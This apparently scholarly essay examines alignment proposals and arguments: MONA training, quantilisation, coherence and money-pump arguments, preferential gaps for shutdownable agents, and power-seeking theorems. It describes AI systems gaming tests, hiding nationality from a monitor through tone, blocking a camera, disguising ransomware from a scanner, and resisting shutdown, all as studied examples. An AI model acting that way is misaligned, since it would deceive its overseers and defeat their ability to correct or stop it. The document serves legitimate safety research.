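Training can also limit how far ahead a system has reason to scheme. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method for this that they developed at Google DeepMind. Its full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to all the reward that follows it. MONA counts only the reward for the action itself, plus an overseer's judgement of how useful that action will be later:

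ordinary training: reward now + expected future rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

Suppose an agent runs a warehouse and earns a reward of 10 a day. It could spend today locking its supervisor out of the controls, earning nothing, and then earn 15 a day for the next 100 days because nobody interrupts it. Over the 101 days, locking her out earns 1,500 and working normally earns 1,010, so ordinary training favours the lockout. MONA ignores the later rewards and scores each option by today's reward plus the supervisor's approval. The lockout earns no reward today, and she is unlikely to approve of it, so it would probably score lower than working normally.

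Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, but a MONA agent has one to control only its present situation, its present reward and the approval it receives. Survival and resources are useful to an agent mainly for what they let it do later, so MONA training gives it much less reason to seek them. The agent still has an incentive to deceive whoever gives the approval.

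The researchers tested the MONA training method in three artificial settings, two of which used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests and bad code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but wrote code that did better on high-quality tests it had never seen.

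In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model stopped mentioning nationality but conveyed it through tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The MONA model did about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality.

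The third was a small simulated grid where an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode once it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. The MONA agent pushed in one box, but it cheated more often when the researchers let it optimise over more steps. Looking further ahead also helped it do the task when the overseer's judgements were unreliable, so a developer can't simply choose the shortest horizon.

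MONA reduces performance because the agent learns only plans whose value the overseer can see. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would have rated it poorly, so a MONA agent would probably never learn to play it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for today's systems, whose harms are still limited, and suggest better monitoring first.

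The method also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as code that checks for the expected tests and returns the expected answers. Developers have to make each step small enough that the agent can't do anything unacceptable within it, and Farquhar and colleagues don't know how small that would be for a superhuman system. MONA doesn't remove goals that come from somewhere else either, so a model that has learned a character that likes to plan ahead may still plan ahead.

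### Picking from the better ordinary actions

Unlike MONA, which changes the objective a system learns, quantilisation leaves the objective unchanged and limits how hard the system pursues it. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as what people would do in its place, weighted by how likely they are to do it. It ranks these actions by its objective and picks at random from the best fraction, q, so with q = 0.01 it picks from the top 1%.

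If people would take some action with probability p, the quantiliser takes it with probability at most p/q, since all its choices come from a fraction q of what people do. Adding up the harm over all actions gives

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour.

With q = 0.1 the harm is at most 10 times that of ordinary behaviour, and with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. Suppose that one in a million of the plans a human trader might choose would crash the stock market. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 would choose such a plan at most once in 10,000 times, whereas a maximiser would choose it every time if it were the most profitable. The quantiliser's bound holds however badly someone has written the objective, which is very useful when nobody can list every failure beforehand. The bound assumes, as *when to use quantilization* makes explicit, that whatever the objective leaves out can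 only make an action worse.

Quantilisers also address an old objection to modest goals. A system whose goal is only a good enough result might build a maximiser, because a maximiser would certainly deliver one. A quantiliser that imitates people would seldom do this, because people seldom hand their decisions to a maximiser. It would also seldom seize control of other people's resources, provided that seizing control is rare in its base distribution.

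That proviso matters because, if one in 1,000 managers would threaten an employee to get a job done and threats work well, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 could threaten employees 10% of the time. A distribution based on dictators' decisions would be worse. Limiting harm this way also limits performance. On Yudkowsky's measure, picking from the top 1% guarantees only about 6.6 bits of optimisation relative to ordinary behaviour. If one in a billion ordinary research plans would cure a disease, this quantiliser would find a cure at most once in 10 million attempts. Lowering q to one in a billion would let it find the cure reliably, but the bound would then allow a billion times the ordinary harm.

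MIRI adds that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. One danger is that the multipliers compound. A disaster that takes ten unusual choices in a row can become up to 10 billion times as likely if the system quantilises each choice separately with q = 0.1.

One of the two methods that Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied keeps whichever of N answers a reward model scores highest. This is similar, because it makes any particular answer at most N times as likely as before. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of such methods, true quality must rise and then fall if hacking occurs at all, and offers an algorithm for finding the point at which to stop. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the score of answers that are unusual for the model, which also reduces hacking. Both results suggest that limited optimisation is better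 than none or a great deal. But they concern the quality of answers, and neither tests whether a system respects anyone's wishes.

### Keeping the letter of a rule

A strong optimiser might obey the wording of a constraint and still defeat its purpose. If no law prevented it, the trading system that makes only legal trades could buy up a town's water supply and triple the price. It could also spend its profits on lobbying for weaker laws. As with the agent that ran the electricity grid, there are too many such tricks to forbid one by one.

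The loan experiment, in which the model kept nationality out of its words but conveyed it through its tone, is weaker evidence than it seems. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in the same way. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The experiment does establish that ordinary training can produce hidden reasoning when it increases reward, even if nobody wants it. Microsoft's draft forbids models to hide their reasoning, but a developer that adopted this rule could accidentally undo it by training models on results alone.

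Training against a detector may make matters worse. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is trained to make money with a computer and discovers it can send people ransomware, software that locks their files until they pay. A simple scanner would catch the ransomware. But if the developers use the scanner's alarms as a training signal, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Under MONA, the agent would get no extra reward for compressing the code unless the overseer saw some use in it.

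The best reply combines approaches. A system is less likely to look for ways round a constraint if it gains little by doing so, and approval for each step and quantilisation are both meant to keep that gain small. Giving weight to what other people want would help too. The people in the town object to paying triple for water, even if the law allows it, and a nice system would count their objection as a reason to leave the water alone.

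### Judging what an agent does

All the proposals that score actions need someone to score them, which is usually harder than scoring results. A trading firm knows its profit at the end of every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. A developer may never find out that a model broke a rule like "don't deceive us".

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways for an overseer to decide which steps to approve. In the safest, she approves a step only if it would help her finish the task herself, but this limits the agent to plans she could carry out. She can instead judge whether the step would help the agent, since evaluating a plan is easier than inventing one. At the other extreme, she could let the agent finish and base her approval on the outcome, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decisions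 of a fixed copy of the model, the cheating returned.

Expert help has its own risks. An overseer might ask a prediction market how well each loan summary would work. Traders could notice the hidden clue about nationality and correctly predict a high score without revealing how the agent would get it. The overseer would then unknowingly reward the cheating. Language models may be able to check whether actions follow a written code, which would make approval much less work, but they would have to be hard for the agent to fool.

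### What successors inherit

A constraint that works on one AI system may not carry over to the successor it builds, as Byrnes's critic objected. Byrnes's answer was to give the system a preference about what happens to people at every stage. Developers could also treat building a successor that violates the constraint as a violation. The system would then have to predict what its successor will do, and its overseers would have to check a design that they may not understand.

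Much depends on whether the system sees respecting people's freedom as an obstacle or as part of what it wants. Someone may resent needing her manager's permission, and would drop the requirement if she could, yet never wish she were free to be cruel to her partner. A system that wanted to respect people's freedom would want its successors to respect it too. Nobody can reliably tell which attitude a very capable system has, because either kind of system would behave well while people were watching.

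Competition can also remove constraints that the systems themselves would have kept, much as Alexander fears it removes other good things. A system that cares only about the distant future can cheat whenever cheating helps it, so, other things being equal, it will get more of the future it wants than a system that also cares how it gets there. The size of this advantage depends on how easily others can catch and punish cheating. Carlsmith accepts that tolerant agents must be able to defend themselves by force against those who won't tolerate them in return. The constrained systems and the people they leave free can enforce the rules on a newcomer that ignores them if together they hold most of the power, but not if a company builds the most powerful system and leaves out the constraints to save time.

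## Does avoiding exploitation force an agent to maximise utility?

Omohundro and Yudkowsky have both used a coherence argument to predict how highly capable AI systems will behave, regardless of how they are built. They argue that an agent whose choices don't amount to maximising expected utility will accept some series of deals that is certain to leave it worse off, and that a highly capable system would not accept such deals.

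### A money pump

*Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, opens with an academic who must choose between three contracts. A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B is an associate professorship at $5,500 and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the higher rank seems worth a slightly lower salary. But she prefers C to A, because the difference in pay is large.

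Suppose she starts with contract A and 100 units of money, and will pay 1 unit for any swap she likes. A dean who knows her preferences makes her three offers:

| Offer | Contract she then holds | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | 100 |
| C in exchange for A | C | 99 |
| B in exchange for C | B | 98 |
| A in exchange for B | A | 97 |

She has the contract she began with and is 3 units poorer. The dean can start again, and after 33 circuits she has 1 unit left.

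She could escape if she knew about all three offers in advance. She would see that she is bound to accept the last one, so accepting the second offer would leave her with A and 3 units poorer. She would prefer to stop at C, having paid 1 unit for a contract she likes better than her first.

Gustafsson blocks this escape by having the dean ask for the money at the start. The agent can pay 1 unit now and keep A for good. If she refuses, the dean will offer her B, and if she refuses that too, she can choose freely between A and C. She knows she would choose C at the last step, so she would take B at the step before. If she refuses to pay, she will therefore end up with B, and she would rather pay 1 unit and keep A. So she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by turning down every offer.

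This is a strong argument against circular preferences. But many agents without circular preferences are still not expected utility maximisers, so the coherence argument has to rule them out too.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is any set of outcomes with a probability for each, such as the paperclip factory's even chance of making 200 boxes or 10. The theorem concerns four conditions, or axioms:

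- Completeness. Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity. If the agent likes one lottery at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, it likes the first at least as much as the third.
- Independence. If the agent prefers 200 boxes to 100, it also prefers a coin toss between 200 boxes and 10 to a coin toss between 100 boxes and 10. Adding the same chance of the same third outcome to both sides never changes which side it prefers.
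- Continuity. If the agent prefers 200 boxes to 100 and 100 to 10, it will give up a certain 100 for a gamble between 200 and 10 when the chance of 200 is high enough, and will refuse the gamble when that chance is low enough.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if someone could give each outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. The agent does not have to calculate these numbers itself.

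Nothing in the theorem concerns exploitation, so the coherence argument needs further premises. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) identifies three and rejects them all: that money pumps support every axiom, that advanced AI systems will avoid being exploitable, and that knowing a system maximises expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

### A robot that only twitches

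Rohin Shah objects that we can't predict how an AI system will behave from knowing only that it maximises some utility function. He imagines a robot that does nothing but twitch. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to whatever the robot actually does in each situation and 0 to anything else it might have done. The robot always gets the highest possible score, so it is a perfect expected utility maximiser. Anyone can construct such a function for a thermostat, a saint or a paperclip maximiser.

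This trick uses a utility function over histories, which scores everything that happens along the way, including the agent's own actions. Preferences over histories can also explain an apparent money pump. In an example from Bales, someone trades an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. If she cares only about which food she ends up with, she has wasted three pence. But she may have wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three, in which case the trades gave her what she wanted. Katja Grace makes the same point in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), using the example of an airline that claims to have money-pumped a traveller who wanted to make the trip.

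Money pumps are therefore a problem only for agents that care about how things end up. Gustafsson replies that we should treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference, since otherwise nobody's choices could count as irrational. That rule is sensible for a theory of rationality, but anyone forecasting what an AI system will do needs to know which differences the system does care about, whether or not it should.

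*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's point but adds that when it is useful to model something as an expected utility maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to whoever is using the model. Modelling the twitching robot this way isn't useful, because its utility function is only a list of its twitches, and an observer would have to know what the robot was going to do before writing the function down. This fits Yudkowsky's rule that attributing a goal to a system should shorten the description of what happens. But people have to study a particular AI system to find out whether the model is useful for it.

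The difference matters for coercion. Suppose a second robot wants to twitch as many times as possible over the next million years. It has a reason to guard its power supply and stop people from dismantling it. The robot that merely twitches has no such reason, though both maximise a utility function.

### Preferences with gaps

*There are no coherence theorems* (Elliott Thornley, 2023) argues that the coherence argument fails at completeness. Completeness looks harmless because an agent that has to choose between two things will choose one of them.

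Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. But she may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still have none if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with even one such gap violates completeness, so no utility function can represent its preferences.

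A trader could try to exploit the gap. The woman has the egg, and he offers her the album for it. She doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so she might accept. He then offers to return the egg if she gives him the album and a dollar. She doesn't prefer keeping the album to having the egg and a dollar less, so she might accept again. She would then have her original egg but would have lost a dollar.

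Her preferences permit these trades but don't require them. Thornley proposes that she follow a rule of never choosing anything she likes less than something she has already turned down. She turned down the egg when she took the album. She likes the egg minus a dollar less than the egg, so the rule forbids the second trade and she keeps the album. She has lost nothing by her own standards, and the rule never made her take an option she liked less than another available option.

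If she looks ahead, the rule will never force her to choose an option she likes less than another one available. Suppose it forbids X, because she likes X less than something she turned down earlier, and the only other option is Y, which she likes even less than X. Then both options are worse than something she could have had, and she would have avoided this position by looking ahead. The proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which offers are coming and that she can reason backwards from them. If she doesn't know what is coming, she may lose money, but Thornley would blame her lack of information and not her preferences.

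Thornley also checked the theorems that writers on AI cite and found none proving that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk a sure loss. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Gustafsson offers a money pump for completeness, but he assumes that only the options still ahead of an agent should affect its choice. Thornley's rule violates this principle because it depends on what the agent has already turned down. Gustafsson defends the principle as a requirement of rationality, but even if he is right, a programmer could still build a system that remembers what it has turned down.

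In the discussion under Thornley's essay, Shah replied that a theorem of this kind is easy to prove. If an agent has a price for every swap and nobody can pump money out of it, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley answered that an agent without cycles may still be far from an expected utility maximiser, and Shah had already acknowledged that giving the agent a price for every swap assumes its preferences are complete. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics but not about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

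Gaps in an agent's preferences may not last, however. *Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, considers the idea that an agent with incomplete preferences is like a committee of utility maximisers. Suppose a committee has two members, either of whom can veto a trade. Half the trades on offer would give the first member 10 units of utility and take 1 from the second, and the other half would do the reverse. With vetoes, the committee accepts none of them. If the members agree beforehand to accept them all, each expects to gain 4.5 units per trade. An agent with gaps may therefore have a reason to commit in advance to accepting such trades, and each commitment makes it behave more like an agent with complete preferences.

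*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) suggests that this process has limits. The paper proves that an agent using a rule much like Thornley's can avoid sure losses even when it is uncertain what will happen. Such an agent would accept the committee's trades, because a plan to accept them all is better for both members. But it could keep its gaps wherever no plan is better by every standard it has. The paper also proves that, in some cases where the agent meets choices it had never considered, some gaps remain however many choices it makes.

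This matters for safety because Thornley wants to use gaps to build AI systems that people can switch off. A system with a gap between shutting down today and running for another year would not prefer to make even a small effort to stop someone from pressing the shutdown button. This design could not work if every capable agent had to have complete preferences.

### Would consistency be worth the cost?

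Continuity is another axiom without a proper money pump. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, another to avoid a 1% risk, and another to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk. Gustafsson finds this almost as bad as being a money pump. But each penny buys the agent a smaller risk of an outcome it dreads, so it hasn't suffered a sure loss. Bales doubts that capable AI systems would have to avoid preferences like these.

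He also doubts that they would avoid every real money pump. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce the kind of circular preferences that ruined the academic. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, although each member's own preferences are consistent. Companies seem to survive this well enough, perhaps because almost nobody is able to exploit it.

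An exploiter would have to know the board's preferences and control the things the board wants to trade. Someone who could do both could usually find an easier way to take its money. Fraud, threats and better information about the stock market can all be used against people with perfectly consistent preferences. A developer who wanted to protect an AI system from losing money might do better to teach it about finance than to check its preferences for cycles.

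Consistency also has drawbacks. No real system can compute the best action in every possible situation, so at best it could approximate expected utility maximisation. And a system with circular preferences might not want to build a consistent successor. If it prefers C to A but its successor prefers A to C, the successor will pay to swap C for A, which the original system would consider a change for the worse.

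Greater intelligence may not even bring greater consistency. Bales cites research suggesting that many animals satisfy the axioms more closely than humans do, perhaps because humans notice more distinctions and so have more preferences that can conflict. He concludes that the risk of exploitation will probably move AI systems closer to expected utility maximisation, especially in situations they often meet, but he doesn't think it will make them full maximisers.

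This weaker conclusion still leaves open what such systems would want. Bales thinks answering that requires evidence about which utility functions AI systems are likely to have, including whether their goals will be open-ended enough to create the incentives on Bostrom's list.

### Training for results

Defenders of the coherence argument have a good reply: logic may permit an AI system to care only about twitching, but nobody will train one to do so. Grace argues that coherence creates a force towards goal-directed behaviour, even if it doesn't guarantee such behaviour. AI Impacts points out that although any behaviour can be described as utility maximisation, not every kind is equally likely. Grace considers three ways the force could operate. A system might notice and remove its own inconsistencies, developers might design or select for consistency, and consistent systems might do better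 than inconsistent ones once people are using them.

Yudkowsky's version concerns reinforcement learning. Training that rewards a system for later results will penalise any strategy that wastes effort going in circles, so a system that started with a strong preference for trading in circles would lose it. Yudkowsky gives the attack on Hugging Face as an example, because agents with arbitrary and conflicting preferences about each small decision could not have carried it out. The attack is good evidence that trained agents can keep working towards a result over many steps, but much weaker evidence that they have complete preferences or care only about results.

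In a debate over Shah's argument, one participant imagined a class of teenagers playing at being stock traders who don't care how much pretend money they end up with and only want to make prices match funny numbers such as 666. Anyone could make easy profits from them, and they wouldn't mind. Another participant replied that these pupils would soon run out of pretend money, leaving only traders who cared about it. Both are right, because the theorems give the teenagers no reason to care about money, but traders who don't care about it can still be eliminated when they need it to stay in the market.

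Whether AI systems will face a contest like that depends on what developers reward. Suppose two companies each train an agent to run a shipping business. One grades its agent only on how many containers it delivers by the end of the year. The other also checks every customs form and lowers the grade for each false statement, whether or not the lie sped up a delivery. Neither agent has any reason to go in circles, but only the first is under pressure to treat honesty as a hindrance. The second may still learn only to avoid getting caught, as Byrnes warns.

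The defenders' reply is therefore a prediction about training and competition, and it could be true of some systems but not others. It would gain support if models became more consistent and gave up more of other things for results as developers gave them longer tasks. Evidence that models' choices still depended on how they reached a result, even when this lowered their score, would count against it. Experiments on the preferences of current language models can test parts of this prediction.

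### Consistent agents and coercion

Suppose an AI system runs a port and could handle more containers by driving the neighbours out of their homes. If its preferences are consistent, it cares only about the number of containers, and forcing people out gives the highest expected number, then it will force them out. It would have no conflicting preferences to make it hesitate.

A different system could satisfy all four axioms and leave the neighbours alone. Suppose it values extra containers at up to 100 points in total, however many it handles, and scores any plan that forces people out at minus 1,000,000. No number of extra containers could then outweigh the penalty for a plan that was certain to force people out. A utility function over actions can express the same kind of restraint, as in the trading system that refuses illegal trades. This restraint would not by itself let anyone pump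 money out of either system.

The continuity axiom does require this system to accept some small risk of forcing people out in order to move more containers, because it prefers more containers to fewer. With these numbers, it would accept a risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 for the full 100 points. Its designers could lower that limit as far as they liked by increasing the penalty, but not to zero. A system that refused even the smallest risk would violate continuity. It might be too cautious to run a port, but no known money pump would cause it a sure loss.

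## Does the usefulness of power mean AI systems will seek it?

Bostrom argued informally for instrumental convergence, listing some means and explaining why almost any agent would want them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of his argument into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use "power" to mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. This is not the same as control over people, and much of the dispute about their work concerns how far the two differ.

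### A robot with an off switch

Their theorems are about Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent acting over time. The model has a list of states the world can be in, a list of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the present state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent collects that number for every step it spends there. A discount rate, γ, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much discounted reward as possible.

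Suppose a robot can either let its owner switch it off or stay on. Shutdown leads to one final state, in which the robot is off for ever. Staying on lets it choose between three final states, which are living in the kitchen, the garden or the garage. Someone who knows nothing about the robot's reward function has no reason to think any of these four states is more likely than another to have the highest reward, so they should give each a probability of 1/4. Three of the four require staying on, so a robot that acts optimally, and is patient enough for only the final state to matter, will stay on with probability 3/4, whether or not it values its own existence for its own sake.

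Turner and colleagues measure the power a state gives an agent as

power = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (best achievable total reward − reward for the present state),

where the average is over the reward functions the agent might have. They subtract the reward for the present state because the agent is already there and can't change that. The fraction in front converts a total over endless time into an amount per step, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1. Suppose the reward for each state is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Once the robot is off, it gets a single such number for ever, so its power is 1/2. While it is on, it can pick the best of three, which averages 3/4.

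### What "most reward functions" means

Treating all four states alike is only one way to model ignorance about a reward function. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that did not depend on that choice, so they counted rearrangements of the rewards. For example, a robot might get 10 for being off and 3, 2 and 1 for being in the kitchen, garden and garage. This robot gets the most reward if its owner switches it off. The four numbers can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The 10 falls on the off state in 6 of them and on one of the other states in 18.

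The split is the same for any four different numbers. "Most" reward functions favour staying on in the sense that every reward function belongs to a family of rearrangements, and in each family at least as many members favour staying on as shutting down.

The general theorem compares two actions. If the possible futures after one action include a relabelled copy of those after the other, the first action tends to give more power. Under some further conditions on how the agent can reach those futures, it also tends to be optimal. Exact copies are rare in realistic environments, but Turner and colleagues prove a version that applies much more widely for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. In their example, the video game Pac-Man, the game ends in a single unchanging state when a ghost catches the player, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. Avoiding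 the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score.

Optimal agents do not necessarily seek power, because having more options doesn't help an agent if it has to go out of its way to reach them. Turner and colleagues give an example with uniformly random rewards, in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3.

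The formula also counts options that an agent could never find. A person who can choose any lottery ticket has a policy that wins the jackpot, but nobody would say she has the power to win it. Turner and colleagues offer a version of the measure for agents with limited knowledge, and acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites later work that extends the theorems to some suboptimal policies and to agents with learned goals.

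These extensions still don't establish that anyone else loses power. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They conjecture, but don't prove, that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say nobody yet has a formal understanding of when power-seeking disempowers other agents. The robot's power comes from being able to reach three places, and the model doesn't include the robot's owner.

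### Power in a decision tree

Markov decision processes assume that an agent adds up rewards over time, which is a substantial claim about its goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) avoids this assumption by using decision trees, which branch wherever the agent makes a choice or chance intervenes, and end in outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, but its utility function can rank the outcomes in any way. At each point in the tree, the agent has a set of lotteries over outcomes that it could bring about by following some plan. Tarsney counts the agent as more powerful when that set is larger.

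One way for a branch to offer a larger set of lotteries is to offer every lottery that another branch offers and some extra ones. Whatever the agent wanted from the smaller set is still available in the larger one, so an agent with a randomly drawn utility function is more likely to choose the larger. Tarsney uses "randomly drawn" to mean only that nobody favours any outcome in advance or rules out any utility function, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. If the extra lotteries enlarge the set in every direction, as money or computing power might, such an agent is almost certain to choose the larger set and will even accept some small risk to get it.

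Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get much the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore it.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, which makes power much harder to compare. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. On one branch, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine become equally likely. On the other branch, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the others at about 8.3%. The table gives the highest expected utility that two different agents could get from each branch.

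| Agent's utility function | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for one dreaded outcome, 1 for the rest | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 1 for one prized outcome, 0 for the rest | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An easy-to-please agent with only one bad outcome wants protection from it, while a hard-to-please agent with only one good outcome wants a better chance of reaching it. Neither branch of the decision is more powerful for both agents. Tarsney uses this kind of case to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which one a random agent will choose, so a forecaster has to know something about the agent's goals.

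The problem shrinks as power becomes more complete. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no expected utility maximiser would prefer any other situation. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so an agent might even run large risks to get it, unless its prospects were already very good. The prediction that AI systems will seek power is therefore most informative for a system with a realistic chance of controlling almost everything. It is much less informative in a world like today's, where even the most powerful agents can't hope for that and pursuing power is risky and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life.

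On Tarsney's account, one agent can have power without taking it from another. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that they would accept whatever toppings anyone suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. People would resist most of what a paperclip maximiser wants, but perhaps very little of what a helpful system wants.

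### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that discussions of instrumental convergence run together three claims:

- Power would help agents with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

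An argument for AI takeover needs the last of these, but most of the evidence supports the first. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his own goals, and he hopes his employer will keep paying him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors, since it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

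Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that even the first claim depends on what it means to promote a goal. On one account, it means making the goal more likely to be achieved. A fortune would promote many goals in that sense, but not a hermit's wish to be left alone.

People often argue for the catastrophic claim by saying that developers will deploy misaligned systems. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but would not disempower anyone. To be dangerous, a system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or value something else so much that what it could realistically gain would outweigh that harm.

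Thorstad finds the known examples of misalignment much milder than this. One agent, rewarded when few tomatoes looked unwatered, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks errors like these become rarer and smaller as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments. In an example of Stuart Russell's, a superintelligence gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

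That answer is good evidence that a model can understand an instruction better than the simple agents could, but weak evidence about what a powerful system would do. Byrnes's observer in the ice-cream queue understood what Ahmed wanted and still didn't care whether he got it, and a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match its behaviour when it has a task and real tools. Thorstad is more convincing when he says that a few small failures in simple systems don't show that misalignment will become catastrophic. Whether it will depends partly on how fragile value is, and on how far a system's moral understanding controls what it does.

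### Dreamland

Thorstad also has three objections to the theorems themselves. One is that they support a different claim from the one the takeover argument needs. Resistance to shutdown helps to explain why people might be unable to stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the system would try. Turner and colleagues' definition of power-seeking is broad enough to include an agent that puts itself in the best position to save the whales.

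This objection is right about takeover, but smaller acts of coercion remain a problem. A system that used force to keep an engineer away from its off switch would be coercing her, even if it did not seek to rule anyone.

His next objection uses an invented place called Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave, but it can move freely between the many harmless states inside, such as different ways of counting sheep. Suppose the robot's owner replaces the off state with a Dreamland of nine states. The robot can still live in the kitchen, garden or garage instead.

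| Alternative to staying on | Harmless states | States beyond "stay on" | Chance that the best state lies beyond "stay on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shutdown | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Dreamland | 9 | 3 | 3/12 = 1/4 |
| Dreamland, if the robot values all its states alike | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |

By the original method of counting, the robot now goes quietly into Dreamland three times out of four. If defenders of the theorems accept this, engineers can easily remove the threat by adding more sheep. Defenders could instead say that an intelligent robot would see the nine states as much the same. That would restore their original figure of 3/4, but it would mean giving up the method, because the result would then depend on which differences the robot cares about and not just on the number of states.

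Defenders can give a reason for treating Dreamland as a single state. If a system's goal is to ship containers, counting sheep doesn't help, and adding a thousand more ways to count them would make no difference. Many systems that companies will want to build will probably have goals like this, since companies mostly pay for results in the outside world. But this defence relies on an assumption about goals, and the theorems were supposed to hold without one.

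The remaining objection is that counting the ways to shuffle a set of values doesn't show how likely each arrangement is. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. These values have 24 arrangements, and helping comes top in only 6. By the reasoning that kept the robot switched on, most versions of this person are criminals. Thorstad replies that an upbringing and an ability to learn from it made the other arrangements unlikely, so the person's decent values were not luck. Adding crimes to the list would lower the share of arrangements that favour helping without making the person more dangerous.

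Thorstad (2024) calls a related weakness "designer neutrality" in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of his criticism. The theorems make almost no assumptions about the people who build an AI system, so at most they show that those people need to exercise some judgement. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this, noting that some arrangements of rewards are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though doing so may be hard.

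The earlier paper also objects that these arguments describe a "wise fool", a system clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand the reasons against doing so. This objection is weaker, because under the orthogonality thesis a system could understand those reasons and still not act on them. Thorstad replies that anyone who expects a system to do this has to argue for it.

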